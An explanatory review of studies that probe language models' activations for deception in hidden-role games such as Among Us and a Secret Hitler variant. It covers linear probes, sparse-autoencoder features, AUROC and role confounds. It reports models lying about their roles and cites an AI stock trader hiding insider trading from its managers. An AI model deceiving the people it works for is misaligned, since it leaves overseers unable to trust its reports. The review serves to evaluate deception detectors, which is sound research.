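# What language models represent internally when they lie in hidden-role games

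## Hidden-role games and how a model's internal state is read

In a hidden-role game, some players have secret roles and gain by concealing them. Examples include Among Us, Werewolf, Mafia, Avalon and The Chameleon. In Among Us, a crew does chores around a spaceship while one or more impostors, who look like everyone else, kill crew members and try not to get caught. When someone finds a body, the survivors meet, talk, and vote a suspect off the ship. Language models can play text versions of these games, and when they are given the secret role, they often deny having it.

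Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of Among Us against one another. After a kill, the game's state showed that one impostor was in the room called Electrical, but that player told a meeting "I was in Medbay the whole time". The player had received its role privately from the game.

The other players could see only the sentence. A researcher with access to the model can also examine the millions of numbers it computes to produce each word. Those numbers might still encode that the true room was Electrical, that the speaker is an impostor, or that the sentence is meant to mislead. Several groups have tried to recover such information, and their results depend a good deal on which kind they looked for.

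### Why the games suit the question

Testing a lie detector requires examples with labels that people trust. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, where a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a further goal. Labeling a case as strategic deception requires claims about what the model believes and wants. They discuss a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. Its false answers may be an automatic response rather than an attempt to change what Alice believes.

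A hidden-role game partly solves the problem of knowing when a model is lying. The experimenter assigns the roles and so knows which player is the impostor. The game logs every move, so a player's claim to have been in Medbay, for example, is easy to check. The impostor also has an obvious reason to lie, since the truth would get it voted off.

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) proposed this use of games early on. In its text game, players search a house for a key while one of them, the killer, kills the others. After an eyewitness accused it, one killer claimed to have been in the bathroom "the whole time", almost word for word the alibi from Among Us three years later. Such talk had some effect. When the older model GPT-3 Curie played the innocents, eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% of the time after one.

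Chi, Mao and Tang (2024), in *AMONGAGENTS*, built a text version of Among Us with 14 rooms and impostors who can pretend to do tasks, and assigned players personalities such as "The Manipulator". Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, dropped the personalities and supplied only the rules, so that any deception would originate with the model.

Studies differ in how far the motive to deceive comes from the game's rules alone. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso never tell the impostor to lie, though their prompt mentions fake tasks and they warn the player to craft its speech carefully because everyone will vote. In *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf environment, the prompts tell the werewolves to conceal their identities and mislead the others. *WOLF* still attributes the resulting deception to role incentives, but such a prompt comes close to an instruction to lie. Smith and colleagues also question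 whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone at all.

### Four things a study may recover

A study that "detects deception" in one of these games may have detected the player's own role, the falsity of a statement, an intent to deceive, or a guess about the other players. Any one of these can easily be present without the others.

The player's own role is the simplest target for a detector, which has to separate impostors from crewmates. The label is certain because the experimenter assigned the role. But a role lasts the whole game, and an impostor doesn't lie in every statement. A role detector should fire even when an impostor truthfully reports walking to the cafeteria.

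Falsity belongs to a single statement. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give the most careful definition. A model's reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything earlier in the transcript. What counts is the model's belief, so a knowing falsehood can turn out to be true if the model had its facts wrong. That leaves the problem of establishing belief, and they accept three kinds of evidence:

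- The transcript itself plainly shows the truth, for instance in a log of moves.
- The model gives the true answer once the experimenter removes whatever pressure or incentive pushed it towards the false one.
- The model's training could only have succeeded if it had absorbed the fact.

A falsehood is contextual if the transcript exposes it, and introspective if a labeller also needs to know something about the model. The Medbay alibi is contextual. A model's denial of a goal it learned in training is introspective if the text contains no trace of that goal. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because the same label applies to every model.

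Intent to deceive covers misleading true statements and excludes honest mistakes. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define deception as a statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead for advantage. Players in Among Us often mislead with true statements. Milkowski and Weninger give the example of a player who says "I finished my tasks quickly" and leaves out the killing nearby. In their games, outright falsification made up only 2.2% of the utterances that their classifier marked as deceptive, so a perfect falsehood detector would have missed nearly all the rest. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately do not try to detect misleading truths.

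Intent is also the hardest of the four to label. Two human annotators who sorted 50 utterances into Milkowski and Weninger's categories agreed on 73% of them. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score each turn from 1 to 10 for lying and separately for deception. They define lying as intentionally saying something incorrect, but in the grading prompt they told the judge to score only factual correctness. The judge could therefore give a high lying score to a crewmate who misremembers a room.

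The last target, a guess about other players, has little to do with lying. In The Chameleon, every player but one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who was bluffing. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to identify the chameleon from a model's activations. They also asked the model directly, which they call a verbal probe. The answer appears nowhere in an ordinary player's prompt, so any information about it in the activations must come from inference. They call this information an internal belief, and say they use the word in the game theorist's sense, for an estimate of a hidden variable, and not necessarily in the philosopher's.

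### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are called activations. Phi-4, the model that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso studied, has 40 layers, and each vector has 5,120 entries. A token's vector also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector at the last word of an alibi can carry information from anywhere earlier in the game.

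To build a linear probe, researchers run the model on texts whose labels they already know, save the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the saved vector. The language model itself stays unchanged. The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the text is, say, a lie. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the lies and close to 0 on the honest statements. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the raw score w·h + b measures how far h points along it. A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a score of 2.1 gives about 0.89.

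The choice of token matters, and studies choose differently. Sobotka and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, just before the model picks an action, reasoning that anything that affects the choice must be present there. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso train on the last ten tokens of each example. Hollinsworth and colleagues often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", write in the answer themselves, and compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

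A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations can recover the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders, auto-labels and steering

A probe needs labelled examples of the thing it looks for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

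h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, or feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token. Training rewards the network for rebuilding h accurately and for keeping nearly all the f's at zero. The dictionaries are large. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and a million features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person would recognise.

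To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. This short description, called an auto-label, is a guess based on a sample. A feature can also separate two classes of text for reasons unrelated to the difference a researcher cares about. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the eight features that best distinguished sentences containing the phrase "living room". One was labeled "mentions of living rooms", but another concerned objects and materials from scientific experiments.

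SAEs also don't generally make better detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probing methods improved performance across 113 classification tasks. With plentiful, balanced data, the SAE probe was selected as the best method on 14 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average performance. Adding SAE probes didn't help overall with scarce data, imbalanced classes or wrong labels either. If SAEs have an advantage, it is that people can read their features, which depends heavily on the auto-labels.

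In steering, the researcher changes the model's activations while it generates text, rather than only reading them, and checks whether its behaviour changes. The researcher either adds a multiple of some direction (h becomes h + αv) or turns an SAE feature up or down. If pushing along an "honesty" direction made an impostor confess, that would be evidence that the direction helps to produce the behaviour. If nothing happens, the direction may only be correlated with the behaviour, or the push may have been the wrong size or in the wrong layer. A strong enough push will make the model's text incoherent whatever the direction represents, so a drop in lying is weak evidence unless the model can still play the game.

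### AUROC, worked by hand

Most of the studies report their detectors' performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and scoring every lie above every honest statement gives 1.0.

Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three honest statements the scores 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. Pairing each lie with each honest statement gives nine pairs. The lies at 2.1 and 1.4 score higher than all three honest statements, and the lie at 0.3 scores higher than all but the one at 0.9. The probe therefore ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

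Calculating the AUROC doesn't set a threshold for flagging statements as lies, so anyone using the probe has to choose one. With a threshold of 0, the probe catches all three lies but wrongly flags one of the three honest statements. With a threshold of 1, it flags no honest statements but misses one lie. The share of lies caught is the recall, and the share of honest statements wrongly flagged is the false positive rate. Both depend on the threshold, but the AUROC does not.

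A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, a linear probe for false statements reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained a falsification. When the threshold was set to flag 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

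A "1% false positive rate" can mean two things. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. As the replicators understood the written method, it averages the token scores within each response and sets the threshold so that 1% of honest responses exceed it. The released code instead pools the token scores from all the responses and sets the threshold at their 99th percentile. This usually gives a stricter threshold, because averages vary less than single-token scores. The replicators matched the published performance only when they followed the code.

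### When lies are rare

AUROC is also blind to how common lies are. Take a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, better than most of the detectors that researchers have tried on games or anything else, and run it on 100,000 statements of which one in 1,000 is a lie. There are 100 lies, and it catches 95. There are 99,900 honest statements, and it flags 999 of those. Of 1,094 flags, 95 are right, which is about 9%. In general, with a share π of lies, recall r and false positive rate f:

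share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This problem is easy to miss in games because deceivers are so common in them. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's standard game has two impostors among seven players. If everyone speaks equally often and every impostor statement counts as a positive, about 97% of the same detector's flags are right. On a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest statements, the balance Hollinsworth and colleagues used in their training data, 99% are right. If one statement in 1,000 were a lie, the detector would need a false positive rate just under 0.1% to get even half its flags right, and few of these studies have enough honest examples to measure a rate that low.

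### The role is already in the prompt

In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's game, each impostor's prompt begins by naming the player, then states "You are an Impostor on the spaceship Skeld", and ends with a list of all the impostors. Every activation after that point can draw on those words. A probe that separates impostors from crewmates may therefore be detecting a representation of hidden guilt, or only a trace of the word "Impostor" in the prompt. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concede that their detectors could be working for the second reason. When they included the system prompt in the text under test, the AUROC was 1.000, the same score a text search for "You are an Impostor" would get.

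The role confound is that a detector may track which side a player is on without tracking whether the current statement is false. Sobotka and colleagues used a control that can provide stronger evidence. In addition to their probe on the model's activations, they trained a second linear predictor directly on the raw game information in the prompt. For some hidden quantities, such as an opponent's type in a repeated matrix game, the second predictor stayed near chance while the probe did much better, so the model must have worked something out. When the prompt states a role outright, the second predictor is perfect, so a probe on the activations can't improve on it.

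Removing the prompt from the tested text helps less than it seems to. If the researcher excludes the prompt only from the scoring, the activations still come from a model that has processed it. The agents in these games also usually write private notes before they speak, and these notes can reveal their role. One impostor in Hollinsworth and colleagues' collection begins its notes with "I am an Impostor and have killed Player 5", but its public statement just proposes discussing who was in which room.

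The direct remedy is to balance lies and honest statements within each role, so that a detector cannot do well at identifying lies by identifying the role, or the reverse. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for their Among Us data, with 1,616 statements in each of four cells: impostors lying, impostors not lying, crewmates lying and crewmates not lying. Crewmates lie so rarely in ordinary play that all of their lies came from replaying a turn with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood, and 1,303 of the impostors' honest statements needed an instruction too. Two of the four cells therefore rely wholly or mostly on instructions about what to say, which the games had let researchers avoid.

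## Among Us: probes trained on simple honesty prompts

If a model computes a signal of dishonesty whenever it deceives, a probe trained to find that signal in one setting should also find it in another. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested this with Among Us. They trained probes on short texts in which a prompt tells the model to be honest or dishonest, then applied them to games in which nobody had told the impostors to lie. One probe separated deceptive turns from the others with an AUROC of 0.996. However, impostors took almost all the deceptive turns and crewmates almost all the others, so a detector that knew only each player's role would have done about as well.

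### The sandbox

Each game has five crewmates and two impostors, and alternates between a task phase and meetings. Impostors can kill crewmates, travel through vents that only they can use, and pretend to do tasks. A meeting starts when a player reports a body or presses the emergency button in the cafeteria. The players then talk for three rounds before they vote. Crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or ejecting both impostors. Impostors win if there are as many of them as crewmates, or if 50 time steps pass first.

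On each turn, the program sends the model the rules, its role, its location, what it has seen and done, and a numbered list of available actions. The model replies with a condensed memory, a thinking process, and an action. Only the action affects the game, and the other players never see the memory or the thinking. The program includes the memory in the model's next prompt, so an impostor's prompt repeatedly mentions its role. In a sample turn that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso print, the memory from the previous turn contains the words "Given that I am an Impostor", and in the new thinking section the model plans to use a task in the Security room "as an alibi".

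The probe results come from 400 games played by Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Phi-4, with 100 games for each way of assigning the two models to the two sides. Llama did better as the impostor and Phi-4 as the crewmate.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also had 18 models play in a larger tournament, and gave each model one Elo rating (the system used in chess) for its games as an impostor and another for its games as a crewmate. Models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively better as impostors. This result describes the behaviour of models from 2025 and earlier. The impostor rating, which they call "Deception Elo", is based on wins, and an impostor can also win by killing efficiently or running out the clock. In a thesis, Mirakhor (2026) examined whether the agents in more than 8,700 games deceived or just won by other means.

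### A judge that knew the roles

GPT-4o-mini scored every turn for lying and deception, and these scores were the labels for testing the probes. For each turn, its input was the state of the game and the player's name, role, memory, private thoughts and action.

Giving the judge the player's private thoughts makes sense, since intent is most likely to show up there. Giving it the player's role is riskier, because a judge that knows the player is an impostor may well rate ordinary actions, such as walking to the cafeteria, as deceptive. For lying, the instruction to score only factual correctness guards against this. The judge got no such instruction for deception, where it had to decide whether the player is "trying to deceive other players", which is nearly always true of an impostor.

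According to the scores, crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth, perhaps to win trust. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the deception label was almost identical to the impostor label. Few scores fell between 3 and 7, so they didn't treat the scale as well calibrated, but they checked examples by hand and judged the yes-or-no labels correct.

A high AUROC for "deception" in this study therefore mostly shows that a probe can identify impostors. Of the two labels, only the lying label could show whether it detects anything more.

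### Four training sets

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on four sets of text:

- **TruthfulQA** consists of factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. There is no system prompt, so the only thing that separates the two classes is whether the answer is right.
- **DishonestQA** has the same questions and answers, with an added instruction to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be dishonest.
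- **RepEng** is a contrast set from earlier work on "representation engineering", again built on instructions to be honest or deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, used contrasting instructions of the same kind at about the same time.
- **Among Us** consists of turns from the games, labelled by whether the player was an impostor or a crewmate.

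The researchers trained a probe on each of the four sets in the same way. They set aside a fifth of the texts for testing and ran the rest through Phi-4, saving the activation vectors of each text's last ten tokens at layer 20, halfway up the model. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from a vector, going through the data four times. They tested each probe, without further fitting, on the held-out texts of every set, including the sets it had not been trained on.

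The choice of layer doesn't seem to have been critical. When the exercise was repeated at all 40 layers, the RepEng probe carried over to the games at most of them, though probes from some of the other sets were more erratic.

The researchers also trained probes on smaller and smaller samples of the same data. These probes performed about equally well on the test texts but pointed in different directions. Their explanation is that a space with thousands of dimensions has many directions that separate any two classes, and that more data makes the probes converge on similar ones. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that Phi-4 has a single deception direction.

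### What carried over to the games

These are the results for two of the probes on Among Us turns:

| Training set | AUROC for lying | AUROC for deception |
|---|---|---|
| RepEng | 0.941 | 0.996 |
| Among Us | 0.863 | 1.000 |

The perfect score in the second row is expected, because that probe was trained to distinguish impostors from crewmates, and the deception label marks nearly the same distinction. The first row is more interesting because the RepEng probe sorted the turns almost without error despite never having been trained on a game. Phi-4's activations must have something in common when the model is instructed to be deceptive and when it processes an impostor's turn.

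That common element could be an intent to deceive, but the probe may simply have learned to detect that a prompt has given the model a dishonest role. In their prompts, the impostor is advised to speak carefully, while the crewmate is asked to communicate effectively and share observations. This is a mild version of the contrast between the deceptive and honest instructions in the training data.

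### Speech without the reasoning

One way to test this is to remove the prompt. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso varied how much of each turn they used. With only the words a player spoke in a meeting, the AUROC was 0.984. Adding the thinking section raised it to 1.000, which is to be expected when impostors write about alibis in their notes. When they included every kind of action, not just speech, the AUROC for the action text alone was only 0.653.

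The low number makes sense because most of a game consists of moves like "MOVE from Cafeteria to Admin", which is the same string whoever chooses it. In the published abstract, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report AUROCs consistently above 0.95 even without the chain of thought. That result is for deceptive statements and doesn't extend to actions in general.

The 0.984 for speech is the study's best evidence against the simplest version of the role confound, in which the probe picks up a trace of the word "Impostor" from the prompt. The strength of this evidence depends on what was in Phi-4's context. The description of the test suggests that Phi-4 processed only the spoken words, in which case the activations could not contain any trace of the prompt.

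But in that case Phi-4 also had no record of the game, so it couldn't tell a false "I was in Medbay" from a true one. The probe must have relied on how impostors talk, such as what they bring up, whom they accuse and how eager they are to move the discussion along. Phi-4 might recognise manipulative talk much as a human reader would, and a monitor that did this reliably would be useful. But it would be judging the text, so a classifier that used only the words might do as well without access to activations.

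If Phi-4 instead processed the whole turn and the researchers scored only the spoken words, the result wouldn't be evidence against the confound. In either case, the 0.984 result is not evidence that the probe detects whether a statement is false.

### False answers that the probes missed

Probes that did very well on the games did little better than guessing on plain TruthfulQA. This looks like the study's least successful result, and it may be the most informative, because TruthfulQA is the only one of the four sets in which the truth of the text varies while the instructions and the role stay fixed.

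Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that the probes were right not to flag the incorrect answers, because a researcher had supplied them and the model was not trying to be dishonest. At best, they say, the model's activations would indicate that the text so far seems factually wrong, which is very different from indicating that the model is being dishonest on purpose.

To check this, they gave Phi-4 the beginnings of incorrect answers and let it continue for 30 tokens. If Phi-4 had intended to deceive, it should have produced more falsehoods. One incorrect answer in the data set is that if you cross your eyes for too long, they will get stuck that way, but Phi-4 finished the sentence with "tired and sore". Another question asks what is illegal when driving in Texas. The incorrect answer is driving without shoes, but Phi-4 wrote that you need a valid licence.

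The six printed examples give the argument only mixed support, though. Given an opening in which Henry VIII holds a turkey leg in his portrait, Phi-4 went on to describe the painting without correcting the mistake. It completed another answer with the false claim that US incomes are less unequal than those of 90% of countries. A rival explanation is that Phi-4 may not represent some of TruthfulQA's incorrect answers as false, since the dataset is full of popular misconceptions. In those cases the probe would have no recognition of falsehood to detect.

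If their explanation is right, as it may well be for most of the questions, these probes detect a stance that the context has put the model in, rather than falsehood. In a game of Among Us, the role sets that stance at the start and it lasts until the end. The probe should therefore fire about as readily on an impostor's true statements as on its lies, and the 0.941 for lying needs an explanation other than an ability to spot lies.

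### Who wrote the text

The researchers collected the activations after the games, which further complicates calling any of this a measurement of what a model represents when it lies. They ran the games through a commercial service that returns only text, then ran finished turns through their own copy of Phi-4 to get the activations.

This is harmless for turns that Phi-4 wrote, because a language model that processes its own earlier output after the same prompt repeats the computation that produced it. But Llama played the impostors in half of the 400 games and the crewmates in the other half. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe the probes' game data only as gameplay from these experiments. Unless they kept only Phi-4's turns, many of the activations come from Phi-4 reading lies that Llama told.

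In that case, Phi-4 is reading lies that Llama wrote. Its activations might show that it recognises the deception, especially since it also sees the liar's prompt and private notes, but they can't show what happened inside Llama. The result therefore doesn't establish that a model's own activations reveal when it is lying. The score of 0.996 would still be encouraging for a company that wanted to use one model's activations to monitor another model's transcripts.

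It is also hard to reconcile with the explanation for TruthfulQA. If the probes don't activate on incorrect answers because Phi-4 didn't choose to give them, they shouldn't activate on Llama's lies either. A defender could answer that the impostor's prompt puts Phi-4 into a deceptive state no matter who wrote the next sentence. That would mean the probe responds to the prompt, as the role confound predicts.

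One advantage of the mixture is that a probe couldn't have told impostors from crewmates just by recognising Llama's style, because each model played each side in 200 games. Separate results for text written by Llama and by Phi-4 would show whether the probe works better on Phi-4's own lies.

### A detector that knows only the role

A detector can score surprisingly well on lies even if it only identifies who is an impostor. In a hypothetical set of 350 statements with the same proportions as the game, impostors made 100 statements, 60 of them lies and 40 honest, and crewmates made the other 250, all honest. The detector gives every impostor statement a score of 1 and every crewmate statement a 0.

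To get the AUROC for lying, pair each of the 60 lies with each of the 290 honest statements, which makes 17,400 pairs:

- In 60 × 250 = 15,000 pairs, the honest statement comes from a crewmate. The lie scores higher every time.
- In 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs, the honest statement comes from an impostor. The scores are tied, and a tie counts as half, so these add 1,200.

The AUROC is 16,200 / 17,400, or 0.93. Among the impostors' statements alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The detector can't tell an impostor's lie from an impostor's truthful remark, but the 250 easy crewmate statements keep the overall AUROC high.

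If the judge labels everything an impostor does as deceptive, the same detector, which detects only role, would get an AUROC of 1.00 for deception and 0.93 for lying in this example. The RepEng probe scored 0.996 and 0.941. The 60% rate of lying is made up, so the closeness of the match is partly luck. But we would expect the general pattern, a nearly perfect score on deception and a somewhat lower one on lying, from a probe that had found only the role.

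The made-up rate also matters less than one might think. If only impostors lie, the role detector's AUROC for lying is

AUROC = 1 − q/2

where q is the share of honest statements that come from impostors. In the example, q is 40/290. If impostors hardly ever lied, q would rise to about 2/7, their share of the players, and the AUROC would fall only to 0.857. In a game with two impostors and five crewmates who take equally many turns, then, a detector can reach almost 0.86 for lying with no information about lies. The probe trained on Among Us roles got 0.863.

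The gap between the two probes hints that at least one of them detects more than a player's role. Suppose both were tested on the same turns and only impostors lied. Both probes separate impostors from crewmates almost perfectly, so the difference between 0.863 and 0.941 must come from how they rank the impostors' own turns. If the Among Us probe ranks those turns at random, the RepEng probe must rank an impostor's lie above an impostor's honest turn about 78% of the time.

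That would be well above chance, but the probe may not be detecting falsehood. The judge scored every step of the game, and impostors lie in meetings, while many of their honest turns are moves. A probe that scored speech higher than movement would show the same improvement over chance. Comparing lies with truthful remarks made by impostors in the same meetings would show whether the probe detects falsehood, and the labels for that comparison already exist.

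### The replies to the objection

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso raise this problem themselves. To address it, they kept the prompts as simple as possible, with just the rules of the game, and published the probe's score for every token in some sample turns.

The simple prompts make it less likely that the researchers scripted the deception, but they don't separate role from falsehood, because each prompt still names the player's role. If anything, a short prompt makes the role stand out more.

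The token scores are a more direct test of whether the probe only detects the word "Impostor". If it did, its score should jump at that word and then settle. The paper plots a running average for one impostor turn and one crewmate turn. In both, the scores climb gradually, and the gap between the two players' scores widens as the text reaches the model's own thinking and action. This is evidence against a pure keyword detector, but the probe could still be detecting the player's role, because the thinking section is where an impostor writes about being an impostor.

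The paper notes that the probe also fires on harmless uses of negative words such as "suspicion", and on deception by other impostors. A probe that detected the speaker's own dishonesty shouldn't do either. This one seems to respond to deception as a topic, which comes up constantly in an impostor's notes. The scale of the running-average plot is marked from 0.8 to 1.0, so the honest crewmate seems to score high as well. AUROC doesn't measure this, but a threshold of 0.5 would probably have flagged both players.

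The experimenters could easily test neutral names next, by calling the sides role A and role B, replacing "kill" with "tag", and checking whether the probe still works. In their conference slides, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso list games "that do not have label information" among their future plans, presumably for a similar reason. Renaming would rule out the keyword explanation, along with much of the influence of what Phi-4 has learned from the internet about how impostors behave. But a player in role A would still be on the side that has to hide, on every turn, so the test couldn't separate the role from the lie. The sparse-autoencoder features they tried on the same games have this problem too, because they were tested directly on distinguishing impostors from crewmates.

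## Among Us and Secret Agenda: sparse-autoencoder features

Two studies from 2025 looked for deception in the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and reached results that seem to disagree but can both be right. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two features that separated impostors from crewmates well. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues got models to lie in a different game and found that features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" mostly did not activate. The two teams chose their features in different ways, and neither tested whether a feature activates differently on a player's lies and on the same player's honest statements.

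### Ten features in Among Us

For this experiment, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso switched from Phi-4 to Llama 3.3 70B, for which Goodfire offered a ready-made SAE with automatically labeled features. They picked the features whose activations differed most between the honest and dishonest halves of DishonestQA, the question set with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then measured how well each feature alone separated impostors' turns from crewmates' turns.

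| Auto-label of the feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining its inability to deceive | 0.526 |
| Four features about factual answers, transparency, humility and encouraging honesty | 0.500 each |
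| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The feature in the last row has the lowest AUROC, 0.182, but it is still informative, since a useless feature would score 0.5. It ranked the two players the wrong way round in about 82% of pairs, so reversing its sign gives an AUROC of 1 − 0.182 = 0.818, the third best of the ten. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this feature responds to people analysing deception rather than practising it. That would fit the crewmates, who spend their meetings working out who is lying.

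Someone has to know that the sign needs reversing. A monitor built from the label alone would have flagged mostly crewmates. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports the same problem with ordinary probes. Probes trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations mostly scored between 0.12 and 0.19 when a model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Reversing the probes permanently wouldn't have helped, because the basic logistic probe scored 0.76 or more when a model lied about itself to convince a user.

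The four scores of exactly 0.500 probably come from features that stayed at zero on every turn, which makes every pair a tie and the AUROC exactly 0.5. A feature that fired at random would more likely have scored something like 0.49 or 0.51. So even in the study with positive results, several features with promising labels were probably inactive.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso emphasise the two best features, but those two could be identified only from the game results. DishonestQA alone gives ten candidates, whose median AUROC in the game was 0.513. Using DishonestQA to select features also makes the role confound worse. Its instructions contain the word "honest" or "dishonest", so the contrast favours features that respond to honesty as a topic or to an assigned persona.

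### A hidden leader in round six

DeLeeuw and colleagues based Secret Agenda on Secret Hitler, a board game about a secret faction in a parliament. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist, and one is the Fascist Leader. The players elect a president each round, and the Fascists win immediately if that president is the Fascist Leader.

The model under test writes only one speech. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote a transcript of five finished rounds, including speeches by the model's own character, and told the model that it was the Fascist Leader. In round six, three players nominate it. One of them warns that silence about its party will count as an admission, another player demands "Liberal or Fascist? Say Directly", and the model has to speak next. According to the rules, players may not lie in speeches, but nobody can check whether they do, and the incoming president can pardon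 a lie.

False answers in Secret Agenda are easy to label because the prompt states the model's side, and a speech that denies it is false. The motive to lie is less natural than in Among Us because the prompt opens with an instruction to play "RUTHLESSLY TO WIN". DeLeeuw and colleagues concede that this instruction rules out any claim about spontaneous deception.

All 38 models lied at least once in the 2 to 30 trials each was given. This doesn't show that they lie often, since a model that lies one time in five has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, lying in 2 of its 10 trials, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied in every trial. Some of the smallest models were confused about their role, so their false answers may not have been lies.

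A model might also deny being a Fascist because its training taught it to disown fascism. To check this, DeLeeuw and colleagues renamed the teams. All six models they tested with teams called Snails and Slugs lied at least once, and models also lied when the teams were called Day and Night or Pink and Turquoise. The political labels therefore can't be the whole explanation.

They also tried a version with Truthers and Liars. In that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declared that it was "aligned with the Liars", which they count as an admission. Qwen2.5-72B, the leader of the Truthers, falsely announced "I am a Liar".

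### Labels that promised deception

To look for the lies inside a model, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a set of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched its auto-labels for words like "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood", and checked whether the features they found were active on the lying transcripts. Only one fired reliably, a feature about secrecy in interactions. Four others were dormant in most of the examples:

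- deception and betrayal
- falsehoods in political speech
- deception and manipulation
- misinformation in news contexts

The same four features did not activate on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment in which an AI stock trader concealed its insider trading from its managers.

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that auto-labelled features fail to capture strategic dishonesty, which is a fair warning against using the labels to detect lies. But the labels may still be accurate, because they describe texts about deception and a good lie is not such a text. For example, the speech in round six is a politician's appeal for trust, so there is no reason to expect a feature for misinformation in the news to respond to it.

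The secrecy feature's success is just as hard to interpret. The whole transcript concerns hidden loyalties, so the feature might well have fired even if the speaker had been a Liberal truthfully claiming to be one. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report testing this. A feature that fires equally on every speech also fires on every lie, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance at separating lies from truthful statements.

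### How both results can hold

Part of the disagreement comes from the way each team kept score. Take a feature that never fires on honest turns and fires on a share t of the deceptive ones. When it fires on the deceptive turn of a pair, it ranks the pair correctly, and otherwise the pair is a tie:

AUROC = t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

With t = 0.35, the AUROC is 0.675, the score of the third feature in the Among Us table. A researcher who checked that feature one lie at a time would find it inactive on 65% of them and would reasonably call it mostly dormant. To reach 0.967 in this way, a feature would have to fire on 93% of the deceptive turns, which is too many to call it dormant. The middling Among Us features are therefore compatible with what DeLeeuw and colleagues saw, but the best two are not.

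For those two, the method of selection matters more. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used data to select the features and read the labels afterwards, while DeLeeuw and colleagues started from the labels. Features selected from data often have labels that nobody would have searched for. *SAE-SSV* (2025) selected features for making Llama 3.1 8B more truthful, and the top one was labeled "Punctuation marks and its associated context".

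DeLeeuw and colleagues got a similar result when they also selected features from data. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered it a chance to trade on inside information, and ranked SAE features by the difference in mean activation between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. The activations clearly separated the two groups. The top features had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation", and none of the four labels they list mentions deception. They take this as evidence that the activations hold information that the labels miss.

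The features may differ only because a response that makes a trade contains quantities and orders, and a refusal doesn't. Making an illegal trade also isn't a lie. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features will differ between any two groups by chance, so the ranking needs checking on new prompts.

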